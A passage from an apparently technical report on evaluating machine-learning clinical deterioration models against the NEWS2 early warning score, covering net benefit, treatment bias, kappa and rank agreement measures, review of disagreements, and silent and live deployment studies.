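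Two of the four outcomes were treatment decisions. The network had learned from decisions at one Boston hospital, and the study counted clinicians as wrong when they would reasonably have treated a patient differently. López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that clinical preferences could affect these predictions. The study did not include NEWS2.

A larger trial in an emergency department found a similar ranking. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that a learned score called RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, at least as high as that of clinicians' intuition and higher than those of the standard scores in the trial. Yet treatment plans changed for only 1 of the 644 patients whose clinicians received the score. Clinicians may already have known the patients' risk, or the score may not have pointed to any action.

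### What a better ranking is worth

The AUROC ignores the cost of false alarms. Net benefit includes it. The hospital first chooses a threshold probability, *p*, which is the lowest risk at which it would want someone to review a patient. Choosing 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary reviews for each useful one, so a false alarm costs 1/19 as much as a correct alert is worth. For *N* sets of observations,

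net benefit = (correct alerts / *N*) − (false alerts / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The model in the earlier example alerted on 60 of 1,000 sets of observations, and 10 of those alerts were correct. At a threshold probability of 5%, its net benefit is 10 − 50/19, or 7.4 per 1,000. A second model that finds the same 10 deteriorations with only 40 alerts scores 10 − 30/19, or 8.4, so avoiding 20 false alarms is worth about as much as finding one more deterioration. Alerting on every set would score 20 − 980/19, or −31.6, worse than the 0 for never alerting. The maximum net benefit is the rate of the outcome, here 20 per 1,000, which a perfect model would achieve.

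A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities. It usually includes lines for alerting on every patient and on none, and the best option at each threshold is the one with the highest line. Poor calibration lowers a model's curve. NEWS totals must be converted to predicted risks before they can be compared this way.

An October 2025 preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, applied this method to 2.16 million admissions at 15 Danish hospitals, with death within 24 hours as the outcome. One of the models, NEWS-Light, was NEWS without blood pressure and temperature.

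| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with vital signs, blood tests, demographics and medical history | 0.932 |
| NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | 0.879 |

The boosted trees' net benefit was at most 1.8 per 10,000 patients higher than that of NEWS. The gap between NEWS and NEWS-Light, which leaves out blood pressure and temperature, was almost the same, at 1.7. By this measure, moving from NEWS to a learned model with access to the whole record helps about as much as adding blood pressure and temperature to NEWS-Light. Adding age and sex to NEWS-Light gave it a higher AUROC than the full NEWS, so on that measure age and sex, which any ward already has on file, can make up for the two missing vital signs.

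In November 2026, *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) described a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* with a similar conclusion. That paper is almost certainly the published version of the preprint, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Both cover 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023 and call the boosted-tree model XGB-EWS. The published analysis has slightly fewer admissions (2,080,765), and its largest gain over NEWS is 1.9 per 10,000 instead of 1.8. Applied to every admission in the study, that gain would be about 395 extra correct identifications, or roughly five per hospital per year.

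The published version also divides patients by NEWS total. The learned model's largest gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0–4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with 7 or more. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients and use simpler scoring for the rest.

The difference between the groups arises partly because they are defined by NEWS. Few patients with a low NEWS die within a day, so no model could gain much there. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, NEWS can separate patients only by how far above 7 they score, while the learned model can still use all its other inputs. The suggestion to simplify scoring for low-risk patients is also hard to put into practice, because staff need a patient's blood pressure and temperature to know that the NEWS is below 5. Among patients with a score of 7 or more, leaving out those two signs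 reduced correct identifications by 60.2 per 10,000.

The benefit of the learned model looks larger in the Yale data. Per 10,000 observations at the moderate threshold, eCARTv5 made about 330 alerts and NEWS about 600, and each set included about 57 correct alerts. If one correct alert is weighted as equal to 19 false alarms, the 270 false alarms that eCARTv5 avoided are equivalent to about 14 correct alerts. That is several times the Danish maximum, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the Yale outcome included transfers to intensive care and this calculation counts observations instead of patients. How much a learned model adds depends on what the hospital wants to predict.

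### When staff act on the score

If a doctor responds to a high NEWS2 total and prevents the deterioration, the alert counts as a false alarm because no deterioration followed it. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give paradoxical results if they ignore the effect of an existing warning system.

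Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody acts. NEWS2 flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. A new model also flags 100 patients, but only 30 of them are among the 60. NEWS2 flags 20 of those 30 and misses the other 10. The hospital uses NEWS2, and staff prevent deterioration in three-quarters of the 40 patients it correctly flags.

| | NEWS2 | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
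| Deteriorations flagged if nobody acts (60 in total) | 40 | 30 |
| Deteriorations flagged in the hospital's records (30 in total) | 10 | 15 |

The new model detects half of the deteriorations in the records and NEWS2 detects a third, even though NEWS2 detects more of those that actually occur. A hospital that replaced NEWS2 with the new model because of this evidence would lose warnings for 20 patients and gain them for 10.

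The bias can also make NEWS2 look more accurate than it is. If a NEWS2 of 7 prompts a transfer to intensive care and the study counts transfers as deterioration, the score is credited with predicting an event it helped cause. A study may overvalue NEWS2 if most of its outcomes are transfers, and is more likely to undervalue it if it counts only deaths.

The size of the bias depends on how much outcomes improve when the score guides care, which is poorly known. Watson and colleagues cite reports that mortality from sepsis and acute illness fell by 20%, and cardiac arrests in hospital by 50%, after hospitals introduced scores such as NEWS. These before-and-after figures include the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Randomising hospitals would give a more reliable estimate. Veeva lists a Danish trial designed to randomise eight hospitals, comparing the standard score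 with one that clinicians can adjust. The trial can measure how changing the score affects mortality, but not the effect of using a score at all.

The Danish preprint used propensity score weighting to try to correct for treatment. The usual form of this method uses the record to estimate each patient's chance of being treated, then gives more weight to untreated patients who resembled the treated ones. It can't adjust for reasons for treatment that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked, and it works badly if staff treat nearly everyone with a high score.

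### What a higher AUROC supports

The Yale comparison is good evidence that eCARTv5 ranks ward patients there better than NEWS does. But the AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients and on their outcomes, so two models that produce the same ranking have the same AUROC, however they produce it. The invented model that used only lactate orders had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than the 0.831 of NEWS2 at Yale.

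Edelson and colleagues say they do not know whether any of the six scores identified deterioration that clinicians had not already noticed. Finding out would require a recognition test, and response curves would show how each score responds to an abnormal vital sign. A low AUROC, like a high one, does not show how a score arrives at its ratings. In Abu Dhabi, NEWS ranked about 32% of pairs wrongly, although it gave points only for abnormal readings, reduced consciousness or the use of oxygen.

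## Measuring agreement with NEWS2

Two models with similar AUROCs can still alert on different patients. A hospital needs to know who those patients are before it relies on a learned model, because staff will have to decide what to do when the model and NEWS2 conflict. Acute hospitals in England have to use NEWS2 for the adults they admit (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*), so such conflicts will be common there.

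Nobody seems to have published a kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, between a machine-learning deterioration model and NEWS2. Joshi and colleagues, for example, compare how well the Wigan model and NEWS2 predict outcomes, but don't report how often the two agree. A hospital can measure agreement itself from stored records, though its clinicians would need some time to review the disagreements.

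### Getting the NEWS2 totals right

Records often lack data that NEWS2 needs, and researchers fill the gaps with assumptions. *Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients* assumed that every patient was alert and not newly confused. *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, a study of emergency patients in China, had no data on supplemental oxygen, so it gave everyone 0 points for it and warns that the result is an incomplete version of NEWS. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* used oxygen scale 2 for all patients with a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), although the Royal College of Physicians reserves that scale for confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure. A patient with COPD but no hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose oxygen saturation was 90% on air, would score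 0 for saturation instead of 3.

In such cases, a model with better data would seem to disagree with NEWS2 when it actually disagrees only with a faulty copy of the score. Agreement can also be overstated. The Salford study *Predicting Acute Clinical Deterioration with Interpretable Machine Learning* filled in missing vital signs from NEWS2 points, which builds in some agreement, and the Wigan model takes NEWS2 as an input.

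Treating a missing value as unknown is safer than treating it as normal. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on six other clinical scores, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in a lower risk category than the correct one. The alternative was to calculate every total the patient could have and ask for more information only if it could change the category.

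If a patient's known readings add up to 4 on NEWS2 but nobody recorded consciousness, the total is either 4 or 7. The right response could be a nurse's assessment or an emergency call, so the hospital should leave the case out of the main comparison and count it separately. If the known readings add up to 7, the missing value can't change the response. Undetermined cases may be common when the data come from written notes. Only 52% of the 584 real case reports that Vera Zúñiga examined contained enough information to determine the category.

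Hospitals might also use a language model to calculate the score from notes. No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have tested this for NEWS2. *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It had GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo calculate the older MEWS for 1,854 simulated patients, ten times each. With a brief prompt, both models were right about 63% of the time. They changed the scoring rules from run to run, added up points wrongly and sometimes used the pulse as the blood pressure. After the team rewrote the prompt to address these errors, accuracy rose to 96.2% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-4-Turbo. In an earlier study, nurses calculated 81.8% of scores correctly by hand.

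Those models are now old. In Vera Zúñiga's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 put 99.6% of cases in the right category when a simulated clinician answered its questions reliably, and 83.5% when the answers were unreliable. A system that used a small language model only to read the notes and ordinary code to do the scoring reached 99.4% with reliable answers and 87.0% with unreliable ones.

Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, used a more thorough design that would suit NEWS2. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 all 384 patient profiles possible under the Geneva score, which is used for blood clots in the lung. The scoring bands of NEWS2 allow 12,000 combinations on oxygen scale 1 and 16,500 on scale 2, so a tester could check every one. If the vital signs are already stored as numbers, a few lines of code can calculate NEWS2 without a language model.

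### Putting both outputs on a common footing

A NEWS2 total is a number of points, while many machine-learning models produce a probability, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number. For a total of 7 and a risk of 0.09, the result is 6.91, but it becomes −2 if the same risk is written as 9%.

This rules out a Bland-Altman plot of the raw outputs. The plot shows the difference between two measurements of each patient against their average, with limits of agreement at

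mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The method suits two outputs on the same scale. For example, *Pilot study for the development of an automatically generated and wearable-based early warning system* compared NEWS2 totals that used a wristband's readings with totals from the vital signs in patients' records. If the wristband totals were 0.5 points higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.2, the limits would be −1.9 and 2.9 points. A difference near the upper limit could turn a total of 4 into a 7.

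To compare a model's predicted risks with NEWS2, a hospital could convert each NEWS2 total to the deterioration rate among its past patients with that total. Rescaling the model's output to run from 0 to 20 wouldn't make the two comparable, because one step on the new scale wouldn't represent the same change in risk as one NEWS2 point. Comparing the risks would show whether the model tends to give higher or lower risks than NEWS2, but not whether the two would alert on the same patients.

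The hospital can compare alerts by matching the model's alert rate to that of NEWS2. It picks a NEWS2 threshold, such as 5, and counts how many sets of observations reach it. If 100 sets in 1,000 do, it sets the model's threshold so that the model also alerts on 100. It then repeats the comparison at a NEWS2 threshold of 7. It should choose the thresholds using records from one period and measure agreement on records from a later period.

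Matching on performance is less stable because it depends on a small number of deteriorations. Joshi and colleagues matched sensitivity and positive predictive value in a validation set with 49 deteriorations, and found that a score of 80 on their model corresponded to a NEWS2 of about 9. In their later data, the model's sensitivity at a score of 80 was between those of NEWS2 at thresholds of 10 and 11.

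Without matching, a difference in thresholds can look like a difference in how the model and NEWS2 rank patients. Suppose NEWS2 alerts on 100 sets in 1,000, and the model alerts on the same 100 plus another 100. Kappa would be only 0.62, although the model missed none of the NEWS2 alerts. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports that, on heart scans, the SonoBase model had a smaller average error than MedSAM2 but a lower kappa at one treatment threshold (0.46 against 0.56). Kappa was lower because SonoBase's errors mostly went in one direction and pushed patients across the threshold. Recalibration can correct this kind of error.

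The chosen alert rate should be one staff can handle. *Partial VOROS* (2025) reanalysed the Yale data of Edelson and colleagues and found that the ranking of scores depended on this rate. When staff could answer few alerts, NEWS2 did best if most alerts had to be correct, but the Rothman Index found more deteriorations if staff would accept more false alerts. The original NEWS did best once more than 5% of observations could trigger an alert. Agreement can also change with the alert rate, so a kappa measured at one threshold doesn't apply to others.

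### Kappa for alerts

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sets of observations. NEWS2 and the model each alert on 100 of them, including 60 that both alert on.

| | Model alerts | Model does not alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 alerts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| NEWS2 does not alert | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 60 + 860 = 920 sets, so raw agreement is 92%. But two systems that each alerted on a random 10% would both alert on 1% of sets (0.1 × 0.1) and both stay silent on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa subtracts this:

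*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

The agreement on alerts is 60%, since 60 of each system's 100 alerts were on sets where the other also alerted. Raw agreement is much higher, at 92%, because it also counts the 860 sets on which neither alerted. Counting these sets inflates agreement more when alerts are rarer. If each system alerted on 10 sets in 1,000 and never on the same one, raw agreement would be 98% and kappa would be −0.01.

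When no category dominates, kappa can be higher even if raw agreement is lower. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* compared ChatGPT with a physician on a five-level triage scale. The two agreed on 85.6% of 139 patients, less than the 92% above, but kappa was 0.78 because they would have agreed on only about 35% by chance.

When the alert rates match, the formula simplifies to

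*κ* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

where *s* is the share of alerts in common and *a* is the alert rate. In the example, that is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9. If alerts are rare, kappa is therefore close to the share of alerts in common, which is easier to explain to ward staff. The hospital should report all four counts from the table as well, because neither figure shows which patients are behind the disagreements.

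### Ordered bands and rankings

A single threshold treats NEWS2 scores of 5 and 12 alike. To keep more detail, the hospital can divide the model's output into three bands that hold the same shares of observations as the NEWS2 ranges 0–4, 5–6 and 7 or more. The next table shows the same 1,000 sets divided this way.

| | Model low | Model medium | Model high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 0–4 | 860 | 30 | 10 | 900 |
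| NEWS2 5–6 | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| NEWS2 7 or more | 8 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 900 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

Ordinary kappa for this table is 0.49, and it counts a disagreement of two bands as no worse than a disagreement of one. Weighted kappa corrects that. In the form that *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses to compare human and automatic marks,

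*κ*w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ),

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of sets in row *i* and column *j*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the number of bands between the two ratings, so agreement costs 0, one band costs 1 and two bands cost 4.

In the table, 76 sets differ by one band and 18 by two, so the observed penalty is 76 + 4 × 18 = 148. The expected penalty is 400.8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 148 / 400.8 = 0.63. With linear weights, which give a two-band difference a penalty of 2 instead of 4, it would be 0.56. The hospital needs to choose the weights before seeing the results.

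Other coefficients can differ even more. In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience*, two experts rating the severity of patients' pain gave exactly the same score only 29% of the time, but their weighted agreement was 96%. Two chance-corrected coefficients for the same ratings were 0.66 and 0.87.

Weighted kappa also does not reflect the direction of a disagreement. It penalises each of the 8 sets with a high NEWS2 and a low model risk as much as each of the 10 with the opposite pattern, though the 8 are far more dangerous if staff trust the model. Disagreements in each direction therefore need to be counted separately. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, the best of 11 language models had a weighted kappa of 0.69 with a panel of cardiologists, but 10 of the 11 underestimated patients'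 risk more often than they overestimated it.

Rank correlation needs no bands or thresholds. Kendall's tau takes every pair of observation sets and checks whether NEWS2 and the model put them in the same order:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order and *D* the number in opposite orders. Suppose five patients have NEWS2 totals of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the model gives them risks of 1%, 2%, 6%, 4% and 12%. Only the third and fourth patients are in the wrong order, so 9 of the 10 pairs agree and tau is 0.8.

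Many patients on a ward have the same NEWS2 total, and this simple formula leaves out tied pairs. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties by replacing the denominator with √((*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂)), where *P* is the total number of pairs and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on NEWS2 and on the model's score.

Rank correlation shows whether the model's output and NEWS2 broadly move together, but it is a poor guide to alerts. In the example of 1,000 sets, 81% of pairs consist of two sets with a NEWS2 below 5, and the order within those pairs rarely matters. The hospital should therefore also calculate the correlation among patients with a NEWS2 of 5 or more. Like the AUROC, tau doesn't measure calibration.

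### Examining the disagreements

The 40 sets that only NEWS2 flagged and the 40 that only the model flagged are the most informative part of the comparison. Suppose that after 20 of the 1,000 sets, the patient deteriorated within 24 hours.

| | Sets | Followed by deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Both alert | 60 | 8 |
| Only NEWS2 alerts | 40 | 2 |
| Only the model alerts | 40 | 6 |
| Neither alerts | 860 | 4 |

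NEWS2 alerted before 10 of the 20 deteriorations, a sensitivity of 50%, and the model alerted before 14, a sensitivity of 70%. Both alerted before the same 8, so the difference comes from the 6 that followed model-only alerts and the 2 that followed NEWS2-only alerts. That split is weak evidence of a real difference. If patients flagged only by the model and patients flagged only by NEWS2 had the same risk, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time.

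If staff could see NEWS2, their responses to its alerts also bias the outcomes, so clinicians need to review the cases too.

The reviewers should judge whether each patient needed urgent attention at that moment, using criteria fixed in advance and only the information available at the time. An alert can be justified even if the patient neither died nor went to intensive care. For example, the patient may have got worse and then responded to treatment on the ward, moved to another specialist team, or had an agreed limit on treatment.

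Reviewers should not know which system gave the alert. The hospital can make this harder to guess by mixing in some sets on which both systems alerted and some on which neither did. Blinding will be imperfect because an experienced nurse can add up a NEWS2 total from the vital signs. To limit hindsight bias, Yang and colleagues suggest revealing a patient's record in stages and locking each judgement before showing the next part. They also recommend that a second reviewer reassess a sample of every kind of result, not just the disagreements. Agreement between reviewers shows that their judgements are repeatable, but they could still make the same mistake.

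Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, offer a useful template for the review. Research nurses started with 4,000 adults at an English emergency department and picked out those who had received a potentially time-critical treatment. Two independent experts then used an agreed list to decide whether each of these patients had received such a treatment or should have. Asking what should have happened avoids treating the staff's decisions as always correct. The experts should see every case in which a model and NEWS2 disagree, because selecting cases by treatment first could leave out patients whom staff wrongly left untreated.

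The reviewers can then sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The data are complete and the reviewers reject the model's output | Low risk at a respiratory rate of 7 | Repair the model or add a fixed rule |
| Limitation of NEWS2 | The reviewers support the model for a clinical reason that NEWS2 leaves out | High total from long-standing, stable fast breathing | Keep the disagreement and explain it to staff |
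| Missing data | The right value would remove the disagreement | Nobody recorded that the patient was on oxygen | Correct the data and recalculate |

Some cases will fit none of these, and the hospital should count them as unresolved. Other disagreements will be trivial, such as when a patient has a NEWS2 of 5 and a predicted risk just below the model's threshold.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate a possible limitation of NEWS2 with a patient who returned from intensive care and later died in hospital. The model's risk estimate reached its highest alert level and stayed there during the last 36 hours, but the NEWS2 total never reached 7. They chose this case as an example, so it doesn't show how often NEWS2 misses such a decline.

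Missing data can account for a large share of disagreements. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared 17 language models with a panel of clinicians on a score for long-term illness. Diagnosis lists that were too incomplete to classify caused 22% to 32% of the discrepancies, and gaps in the models' medical knowledge caused 42% to 58%. Filling in missing values can hide this problem in learned models. BNP, a blood test for strain on the heart, was missing from 92% of the Wigan model's data, and the team entered a normal value instead. Refitting the model without BNP barely changed its performance, so the missing results probably did little harm in this case.

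### When NEWS2 is high and the model's risk is low

The 8 sets with a NEWS2 of 7 or more and a low model risk should be considered separately. NEWS2 calls for an emergency assessment of these patients, and a nurse who trusted the model might delay it. The hospital should review every such case instead of a sample. It should also review any patient with a single reading in a 3-point band and a low model risk, because a dangerously slow respiratory rate can be the only abnormal reading.

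A low death rate in this group isn't enough to show that the model was right. If none of the 8 patients deteriorated, the true rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases with no deterioration. At 8 cases per 1,000 sets of observations, the hospital would need about 37,500 sets to find them. Even then, the patients may have done well because staff responded promptly to their high NEWS2.

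The reviewers therefore need a good clinical explanation for each low risk the model predicts, such as fast breathing that has been stable for weeks. Age or frailty is not a good explanation if the model predicts a low risk only because staff rarely transfer old or frail patients to intensive care.

How much these cases matter depends on what staff do when the model gives a low risk. Joshi and colleagues set their model's lower alert level above the point that matched a NEWS2 of 7, so that hospitals could use it alongside NEWS2. A low model risk then doesn't cancel a NEWS2 alert, and the model's failure to respond doesn't harm the patient. A hospital that let a low model risk cancel a NEWS2 alert would need much stronger evidence.

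### Repeated readings, sample size and subgroups

A patient who has long breathed fast can account for many of the 40 alerts that come only from NEWS2. Suppose the 1,000 sets come from 100 patients with 10 sets each, and the correlation between whether the two systems agree on one set and whether they agree on another from the same patient is 0.5. The sample then carries less information by a factor of

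1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5,

where *m* is the number of sets per patient and *ρ* is the correlation. The 1,000 sets are worth about 180 independent ones.

An approximate standard error for kappa is √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *n* is the number of independent sets. With 1,000 independent sets, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 would be about 0.46 to 0.65. Allowing for repeated readings widens it to about 0.34 to 0.77. To estimate kappa to within 0.05, the hospital would need about 3,500 independent sets, or roughly 19,000 from patients with 10 sets each. In practice, it can get the interval from the spread of kappa across a thousand or more resamples, each made by drawing patients at random with replacement and keeping all of each patient's readings together.

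Small samples can make estimates of agreement very imprecise. The weighted kappa of 0.69 for cardiovascular risk came from 30 written cases and had an interval of 0.44 to 0.84. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of software risks with recorded incidents, using 17 items. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement might have been no better than chance.

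Pooling data from different wards can make NEWS2 and the model appear to agree even if they agree no more than chance on each ward. Suppose each system independently alerts on a random half of 100 observation sets from an acute ward and a random 2% of 900 sets from a quieter ward. Kappa is about 0 on each ward but 0.33 for the two together, because both systems alert more often on the acute ward. The hospital should report kappa for each ward as well as overall.

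Agreement can also be worst among the sickest patients, who matter most. In the study of the long-term illness score, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.56 for them. *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* reports that the development of NEWS2 did not include older patients, so they need a separate check. Patients with lung disease, for whom *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* tested scores that use trends, also need one. More disagreement in these groups could come from a fault in the model or in NEWS2, so the reviewers should see enough cases from each group to tell which.

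### Agreement over time

Counting each set of observations separately can exaggerate disagreement. If the model alerts at 10:00 and NEWS2 alerts at 12:00 for the same patient, both alerts count as disagreements, though the two systems differ only by two hours. The hospital should also measure agreement by stay, counting alerts from the two systems as a match if they occur within a fixed window, such as four hours, and recording which came first.

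An unstable model can also agree with NEWS2 at one moment and disagree soon afterwards with no change in the patient. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured instability by averaging how fast the predicted risk changed between predictions up to 10 minutes apart. They also counted how many times each patient's predicted risk crossed the alert threshold, which they called flips. When predicting dangerously high potassium, a neural network based on GPT-2 averaged 1.71 flips per patient, and a version that first forecast the patient's next readings averaged 0.31. The language model Qwen3-32B was the least stable on every task.

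On a ward where nurses take observations every few hours, flips are the more practical measure. Fewer flips aren't always better, because a model whose output never changed would have none and would miss real changes in the patient. The model's flips can be compared with those of NEWS2, whose total also moves back and forth when a reading stays near the edge of a band. Staff will probably lose trust in a learned model that flips more often than NEWS2 on stable patients.

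Agreement also changes over months as patients, staff and recording habits change. The hospital should measure it again at fixed intervals and whenever someone refits the model or revises the score.

### Setting the limits in advance

The hospital should write down what would count as a failure before it runs the comparison. Otherwise, it can call a kappa of 0.56 reassuring or worrying depending on whether it likes the model. Conventional labels such as "moderate", the usual one for 0.56, don't help much because they aren't based on the harm a disagreement might do.

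No study seems to have established the right limits for a learned model and NEWS2. The limits below are invented examples of the form they could take.

| Measure | Invented limit | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low model risk with an extreme reading | No case that reviewers class as model error | Repair the model or add a fixed rule before use |
| Deterioration when NEWS2 is 7 or more and the model's risk is low | Upper confidence limit below 2% | Never let the model overrule NEWS2 |
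| Share of alerts in common at matched rates | At least 50% | Review more disagreements before use |
| Disagreements due to missing data | At most 10% | Correct the data and repeat the test |
| Change in the share of common alerts between quarters | At most 10 percentage points | Find the cause and recalibrate if necessary |

Passing the second test wouldn't on its own justify letting the model overrule NEWS2, since those patients may have done well because of their NEWS2 alerts. The table sets no minimum for kappa, which can't distinguish useful disagreements from dangerous ones. It also sets no maximum for agreement, though if agreement is very high, the hospital should question what it would gain from the model.

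### How much agreement is desirable

The case for wanting disagreement follows from the arithmetic. At matched alert rates, the model's gain in sensitivity over NEWS2 is

(deteriorations flagged only by the model − deteriorations flagged only by NEWS2) / all deteriorations,

which is (6 − 2) / 20, or 20 percentage points, in the example. If the two always alerted together, the gain would be zero. A model that perfectly reproduced NEWS2 would save nurses some arithmetic, but so would a short program that calculated the score. Anyone who demands close agreement is therefore asking the model to give up the advantage that justified building it.

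The points that NEWS2 gives for extreme readings reflect dangers that clinicians recognise. A learned model is most likely to be wrong about these readings because they are rare in its training records. If it gives a low risk to a patient breathing 7 times a minute, the most likely explanation is a fault in the model. A model can also disagree with NEWS2 for bad reasons in ordinary cases, for instance because it responds to a hospital's ordering habits.

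Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different patients. When a reading is extreme or the NEWS2 total is very high, a hospital should expect the model to agree closely with NEWS2 and should require an explanation for each exception. Totals of around 3 to 6 often combine several small abnormalities and depend most on the weights a committee chose, so disagreement there is welcome if evidence from outcomes and reviewers favours the model. The hospital can then use net benefit to judge whether the changed alerts are worth having.

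Agreement doesn't show that a model responds to physiology either. Suppose staff usually order a lactate test when NEWS2 reaches 5, and the model relies on that order. The model will alert on many of the same patients as NEWS2, but because of the order rather than the vital signs. Kappa could be high, yet the model would give no warning when staff had no time to order the test.

To check for this, the hospital can take the 60 sets on which both the model and NEWS2 alerted, remove the test orders and results from copies of the records, leave the vital signs unchanged, and run the model again. If most of the model's alerts disappear, its agreement with NEWS2 depended on the staff's response. The NEWS2 sweep described earlier instead changes the vital signs and leaves the orders alone.

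## Studies of models in live use

A hospital can run every test described so far on stored records. To find out whether a model works on data as they arrive, the hospital has to run it silently, meaning on live data but without showing staff its output. To find out whether patients do better when staff see the alerts, the hospital has to compare patients whose staff see them with patients whose staff do not.

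### Silent running

A stored record is more complete than the data a live model receives. Suppose a nurse measures a pulse of 125 at 10:00 and types it in at 10:40, the model next runs at 10:45, and the patient goes to intensive care at 12:00. A test that uses the time of measurement would count two hours' warning, but staff on the ward would have had an hour and a quarter. Staff also complete and correct charts afterwards, so a consciousness level in the stored record may have been missing when the model ran.

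Live data feeds can break without anyone noticing. If the laboratory renames its lactate test, the model may stop receiving lactate results, and if the software fills the gap with a normal value, the predictions will still look plausible. The hospital can catch such faults by saving every input and prediction during the silent period, rerunning the model a month later on the completed records, and comparing the two sets of predictions.

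Running a model silently also gives a realistic count of alerts. The Epic Deterioration Index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In a hospital with 600 patients, that makes 57,600 predictions a day, so alerting on one prediction in a thousand would produce about 58 alerts. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, describes a model that updates every 20 minutes. After it pages staff about a patient, it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. During the silent period, a hospital can apply its own rule for pausing repeat pages and count how many pages each team would have received.

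The silent period has to be long enough to give precise estimates. If 20 of 100 independent alerts precede a deterioration, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value is about 12% to 28%. With 400 alerts and the same rate, it narrows to about 16% to 24%.

A hospital should first run the model silently, without showing staff its scores, because this is the last chance to observe outcomes that the model has not influenced. Staff will still be responding to NEWS2, so the outcomes reflect existing care. The hospital can use the same data for the recognition test and the comparison with NEWS2, but it cannot learn how staff will respond to alerts, since nobody receives them.

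Silent alerts can also supply a comparison group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a 2024 study of 2,740 patients in which the software generated alerts for everyone but sent them for only some. Patients whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. Because the same model generated alerts for both groups, they are easier to compare than patients with and without alerts. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

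### What changes when staff see the alerts

When staff respond to a learned model's alert and prevent a deterioration, the correct alert is counted as false, as already happens with NEWS2. If 20 of every 100 alerts preceded a deterioration while the alerts were hidden from staff, and staff who see them now prevent half of those deteriorations, the positive predictive value falls from 20% to 10%. It would stay at 20% if staff ignored every alert, so the model scores higher on this measure when its alerts prevent fewer deteriorations.

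Accuracy figures from before the launch no longer describe the model in use. Researchers instead have to test whether patients do better with the alerts than similar patients do without them. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how they choose the comparison patients.

### Automatic calls in New Jersey

In a July 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 New Jersey hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health. The software automatically notified the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest-risk category (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and compared outcomes before and after the hospitals introduced the system.

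| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

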